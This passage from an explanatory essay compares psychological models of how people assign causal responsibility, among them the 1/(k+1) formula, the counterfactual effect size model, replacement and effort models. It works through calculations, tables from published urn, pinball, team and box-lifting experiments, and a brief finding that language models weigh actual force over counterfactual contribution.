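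More strangely, Cushman found that when someone tried to cause harm and failed, people assigned less blame and punishment if the harm then came about by independent means than if it never came about. For example, they would blame a failed poisoner less if the victim died of something unrelated. The poisoner's beliefs and desires are the same in both cases, so the degree of blame before the act is too. The degree of responsibility for a death is 0 in both, and someone who knows all the facts has no reason to change either number.

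## Do other psychological models predict the ratings better?

Criticality and norms explain some of the ratings that 1/(k+1) gets wrong, but they have to be added to the formula separately. Other models don't count changes, and start instead from how closely an act and an outcome are associated, how easily someone else could have stepped in, how hard each person tried, or whether the act would have worked in other circumstances.

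### Imagining many alternatives

In *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, Quillien and Lucas (2023) propose the counterfactual effect size model, in which people imagine many versions of what happened. In each version, every basic fact keeps its actual value with probability s. Otherwise it takes a random value, according to how likely each value was beforehand. In simple causal structures, the strength of a cause is its correlation with the outcome across these versions. The value of s that best fitted their experiments was 0.73.

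Suppose Jack and Bill both vote yes, and each had been equally likely to vote either way. In the imagined versions, each votes yes with probability p = 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.865. The correlation between Jack's vote and the policy's passing is then

- √((1 − p)/(2 − p)) = 0.34 if one yes is enough;
- √(p/(1 + p)) = 0.68 if the policy needs both votes.

The first number is almost exactly half the second, just as Jack's degree of responsibility is 1/2 under the first rule and 1 under the second. The match is partly luck, because it depends on s and on how likely each man was to vote yes. But it also arises because most of the imagined versions are close to what happened, so an act that was pivotal, or nearly so, makes a difference in many of them.

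The two measures come apart in larger committees. Quillien and Lucas don't report the values below, but they follow from the model for a yes voter on a committee of five, with the same assumptions:

| Threshold | Yes votes | 1/(k+1) | Effect size model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 5 | 1/5 | 0.02 |

Like Langenhoff and colleagues' participants, the effect size model gives a lone yes vote more weight than one of five votes that were all needed, and it does so without a separate term for the number of voters. It predicts the sizes of the differences less well. When one yes vote is enough, its predictions fall more between one and two yes votes than between two and five, whereas the importance ratings fell more between two and five.

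### Lucky draws

Quillien and Lucas's own experiments used games of chance, in which they could set the probabilities exactly. In one game, a player draws a ball from each of three urns and wins with at least two coloured balls. The chances of drawing a coloured ball are 5%, 50% and 95%. One group of participants saw a player draw three coloured balls, and another saw a player draw them only from the first two urns. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that the player won because of a particular ball. The model's values in this table again follow from s = 0.73:

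| Coloured balls drawn | Ball rated | 1/(k+1) | Effect size model | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5% urn | 1/2 | 0.33 | 5.52 |
| All three | 50% urn | 1/2 | 0.46 | 6.52 |
| All three | 95% urn | 1/2 | 0.19 | 5.12 |
| First two only | 5% urn | 1 | 0.66 | 7.65 |
| First two only | 50% urn | 1 | 0.47 | 6.36 |

The ball from the 50% urn is the most informative case. It went from being one change away from pivotal in the first game to being pivotal in the second, which doubled its degree of responsibility, but its rating did not rise. The effect size model gives it nearly the same value in both games.

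Adding criticality to 1/(k+1) doesn't help. Before anyone draws, a coloured ball from the 50% urn is more critical than one from the 5% urn, because the player can usually count on the 95% urn for the other point. Both balls were pivotal in the second game, so 1/(k+1) gives them the same score and the combined model ranks the 50% ball higher, but participants ranked the 5% ball higher.

The results also count against Icard and colleagues' measure, which combines necessity and sufficiency. It predicts that the 95% ball will get the highest rating when all three are coloured, but that ball got the lowest. In a smaller study of 37 people, a player drew coloured balls from four urns when three would have been enough. People gave higher ratings to balls from the 10% urns than to balls from the 90% urns (6.45 against 5.35), which is again the opposite of what the measure predicts.

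But it did better in a third game, which required an orange ball and at least one purple ball. There were two purple urns, so when a player drew a purple ball from each, either one was unnecessary. A fourth study used a kind of pinball, in which a top flipper sends a ball to one of two lower flippers. The table shows each model's correlation with the average ratings. Quillien and Lucas don't report correlations for 1/(k+1), so those in the table come from applying the formula to their averages.

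| Game | 1/(k+1) | Effect size | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three urns | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Orange and purple balls | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Pinball | – | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The formula does surprisingly well for a measure that ignores probability and has no free parameters. It predicts the ratings better than the necessity and sufficiency measure in one game and better than the effect size model in another. But each correlation in the first two rows is based on only five average ratings, so the order of the ratings within a game is more informative than the correlations.

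In the pinball game too, the largest effect was one that k predicts. People agreed more strongly that the player had won because of the top flipper if the ball would have missed on the other side (7.11) than if it would have gone in there too (4.95). But ratings were also slightly lower (5.91 against 6.10) if the lower flipper that the ball never reached usually pointed towards its bucket, whichever way it pointed this time. The effect size model predicts this, since people would imagine versions in which the ball goes the other way and the player still wins.

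The question in all these experiments was why a player won, and nobody could be at fault for a draw from an urn. The results are therefore better evidence about causal judgment than about responsibility.

### The team games again

Quillien and Lucas also applied the model to the earlier ratings of teammates, assuming that each player had an even chance of success. They fitted it to all but one of the cases in an experiment, predicted the case they had left out, and repeated this for every case. They did the same for the model that combines pivotality with criticality. These are the typical prediction errors:

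| Experiment | Effect size | Pivotality and criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking contest | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Dot-clicking game | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Zultan and colleagues' second team | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Lagnado and colleagues' teams | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The effect size model predicts the ratings best every time, but the margin is substantial only in the dot-clicking game. Quillien and Lucas conclude that people needn't work out pivotality or criticality. They show in the *Supplementary Information* that the model's values rise with pivotality when criticality stays the same, and with criticality when pivotality stays the same, although people respond more strongly to criticality than the model does.

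The effect size model has a more serious problem with criticality. When both members of a two-person team fail, the model gives each 0.68 if one success would have been enough and 0.34 if the team needed both. In teams of four, the values are 0.45 and 0.05. Lagnado and colleagues found that people instead held members more responsible when the team needed everyone to succeed. Changing the assumed chance of success can't fix this while s is 0.73, because at that value people would imagine each player failing at least 73% of the time. The model is therefore wrong in the same way as 1/(k+1) in the case that led Lagnado and colleagues to add criticality.

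### If someone else had stepped in

Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, change the question people are supposed to ask. Instead of imagining that a person had acted differently, people imagine that the person was unavailable and someone else had to take over. In their experiments, a village can build a ship if a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor help. If the carpenter had said no, the village would have asked its other carpenters one by one. If carpenter i would have agreed with probability pᵢ, the chance of finding a replacement is

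1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The higher this chance, the less responsible the original carpenter is for the ship.

If each replacement would have agreed with probability 1/2, the chance of finding nobody is 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for zero to three replacements. The formula 1/(k+1) gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, if k counts the replacements who would have had to be unavailable. So the replacement model approximates Chockler and Halpern's formula here, and is identical to the alternative function 1/2ᵏ. (Counting this way excludes contingencies in which an available carpenter inexplicably fails to step in. It is the same restriction that gave Suzy 1/2 when Billy was her backup.)

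In the first experiment, 50 people rated craftspeople and another 50 rated gears in a machine, each with zero to three replacements. Ratings fell as the number of replacements rose, and the first replacement lowered them most. The model's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for craftspeople and 0.96 for gears. These high correlations are limited evidence for the model, because it makes only four different predictions and has three parameters to fit: the probability p, and the intercept and slope that convert its values into ratings. Wu and Gerstenberg also point out that Chockler and Halpern's formula predicts the same pattern.

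A second experiment distinguished between the two by varying how busy the other craftspeople were. With four replacements, k is 4 whether or not they are busy, but the average rating was 69.5 when all four were busy and 63.3 when all four were likely to be free. For craftspeople, allowing different probabilities for the two kinds of replacement raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.91. This required one more fitted parameter, but the improvement held up in cross-validation. For gears, which could be more or less brittle, the correlation was 0.92 with either one probability or two, though cross-validation again favoured two.

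These effects are small on a scale from 0 to 100, and people varied considerably. A model that gives every contributor the same rating was the best fit for 17 of the 50 participants who judged craftspeople. One participant in the first experiment explained that the ship needed all three trades, so all three people shared equally in its success. Wu and Gerstenberg write that no existing model of responsibility can capture the differences they found. The effect size model apparently could, because the carpenter's help is less correlated with the ship's success when a replacement is more likely to be available.

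The third experiment is harder for both models to explain. One hundred students also learned how available the contributors themselves had been beforehand. They held a gear more responsible if it had been less brittle, and so less likely to need replacing. The effect for craftspeople was in the same direction but could have been zero. The replacement model doesn't include a contributor's own availability, so Wu and Gerstenberg added it as a separate predictor, and the correlations were then 0.92 for craftspeople and 0.98 for gears. The effect size model predicts the opposite effect, at least for a contributor with no replacements, because an act that was almost certain anyway varies too little to correlate strongly with the outcome. Participants' comments suggest that some of them assumed a sturdy gear also worked better, which may explain the result. If so, they were judging the quality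 of the contribution as well as the need for it.

### Effort

The craftspeople all did their jobs, so the task didn't distinguish them by effort. Effort does vary in the task used in *Actual or counterfactual?*, where Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues describe seven models from earlier research on how people judge two contestants lifting a box. Each contestant's force is their strength multiplied by their effort, which ranges from 0% to 100%. The lift succeeds if their combined force is at least the weight of the box.

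Three of the models are based only on what a contestant actually contributed, in force, strength or effort. Three others are based on who could have changed the result by trying harder after a failure or less hard after a success. The last model averages the effort model with a counterfactual model that includes both contestants.

For example, suppose both contestants have a strength of 5 and the box weighs 5. A makes 20% effort and B 60%, so their forces are 1 and 3, and they fail. To save the lift alone, A needed at least 40% effort. That covers 61 of the 80 higher levels in steps of 1%, so A could have changed the result with probability 0.76. B needed at least 80%, which covers 21 of 40 higher levels, or 0.53. Each contestant's blame in the counterfactual model is the average of their own probability and one minus their partner's:

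| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Effort not made | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Counterfactual model | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Average of the two | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 1/(k+1) | 1 | 1 |

Either contestant could have saved the lift, so both were pivotal, and Chockler and Halpern's formula, 1/(k+1), gives them equal responsibility. The counterfactual model also differs from the formula in principle, because it assigns a person less blame when their partner could easily have saved the lift, whereas under the formula two people can both be fully responsible.

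In four experiments with 717 people, the averaged model described the ratings best. Its weights are equal, so it adds no free parameters. But the seven models compared did not include 1/(k+1) or the effect size model, so the result shows that actual effort matters but not which account of the alternatives is right. In *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*, Xiang, Landy and colleagues later used the same kind of task to study how people give bonuses.

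Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues then gave the task to ten language models. Unlike people, most of them assigned responsibility mainly by force. The difference appeared almost entirely in failures. After failures, GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.71 with the force model and only 0.34 with the averaged model; after successes, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.79. Successes are therefore a poor test of these theories, since psychological models based on quite different ideas make similar predictions about them. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) reports the same reliance on force in three language models, for rewards as well as responsibility. The ten language models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may answer differently.

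### Would it have worked anyway?

A causal link is robust if it would hold under many different conditions. Robustness is almost the reverse of k, which measures how much must change before an act makes a difference. Two pivotal acts both have a degree of responsibility of 1, even if one of them worked only by a fluke.

According to Quillien and Lucas, who cite experiments by Grinfeld and colleagues (2020) among others, people generally consider robust causes better causes. Robustness also helps explain why intention matters. A boy who meant to break a vase with a ball would have adjusted his aim if the vase had stood slightly further left, but the same small change would have saved the vase if he had hit it by accident. Robustness may also explain why Lagnado and colleagues' participants blamed an indispensable player more when more teammates had succeeded.

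Robust causes usually also make their effects more likely, so the effect size model gives them higher scores without needing a term for robustness. To separate robustness from effect size, the supplement compares a drug that cures 25% of all patients with one that cures 50% of the half who carry a certain gene and nobody else. Both cure a quarter of patients overall, but the first is more robust. Quillien and Lucas say that when a patient takes one of the drugs and recovers, their model seems to give the less robust drug a higher score, because in most of the versions of the case that people imagine, the patient still has the gene.

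That depends on how one models the remaining luck. If it is drawn anew in every imagined version, the second drug works in about 43% of them (0.865 × 0.5) and the first in 25%. But if the patient's luck also tends to stay as it was, as the model's general rule implies, the second drug works in about 75% and the first, more robust drug in about 80%. The evidence doesn't settle the matter either, since Quillien and Lucas report that the direction of the effect in Grinfeld and colleagues' fourth experiment depended on the exact wording of the question.

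### Comparing the rivals directly

*Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) describes a more recent experiment on a realistic situation with uncertain causal links and with both immediate and more distant causes. People judged how things might have turned out differently and which cause was responsible. A new model, the Exogenous Sampler, predicted each kind of judgment as well as the leading models did. Its advantage is that it specifies the mental steps by which people reach their answers, while the effect size model describes only the answers. But all the models, including the new one, failed in some ways.

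Any account based on what would have happened without a person has difficulty with distant causes. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, two agents contribute in turn to a victim's death. Participants put the probability that the victim would still have died at 14.8% without the first agent and 22.6% without the second. By that standard the first agent mattered more, yet people tended to rate the second as more of a cause and more to blame. The effect size model can allow for this, because if the first agent affects the outcome only through the second, the second agent's act must correlate with the outcome at least as strongly as the first agent's. However, Quillien and Lucas leave testing the model on causal chains to future research.

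Other recent experiments suggest that a better account of alternatives won't be enough to predict the ratings. Wu studied cases in which one agent helps or hinders another, sometimes only by signalling an intention. The best model of people's responsibility judgments combined the intentions people inferred with a counterfactual measure of causation.

The rivals also differ in how much they have to fit:

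| Model | Numbers to fit, besides the rating scale | Correlations with average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(k+1) | none | 0.72 and 0.84 (urns), 0.77 (teams) |
| 1/(k+1) with criticality | one weight | 0.90 (teams) |
| Effect size | s | 0.80 to 0.99 (urns and pinball) |
| Replacement | one or two probabilities | 0.78 to 0.99 (ships and machines) |

The correlations come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the models. The fitted parameters are more informative when they can be checked against other experiments. Quillien and Lucas used one value of s for three experiments, and it falls between the best-fitting values from earlier studies of counterfactual reasoning, 0.53 and 0.77. The replacement model's probabilities were less stable. The best-fitting probability that a busy craftsperson would help was 0.25 in the second experiment and 0 in the third, although both experiments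 described busy craftspeople the same way.
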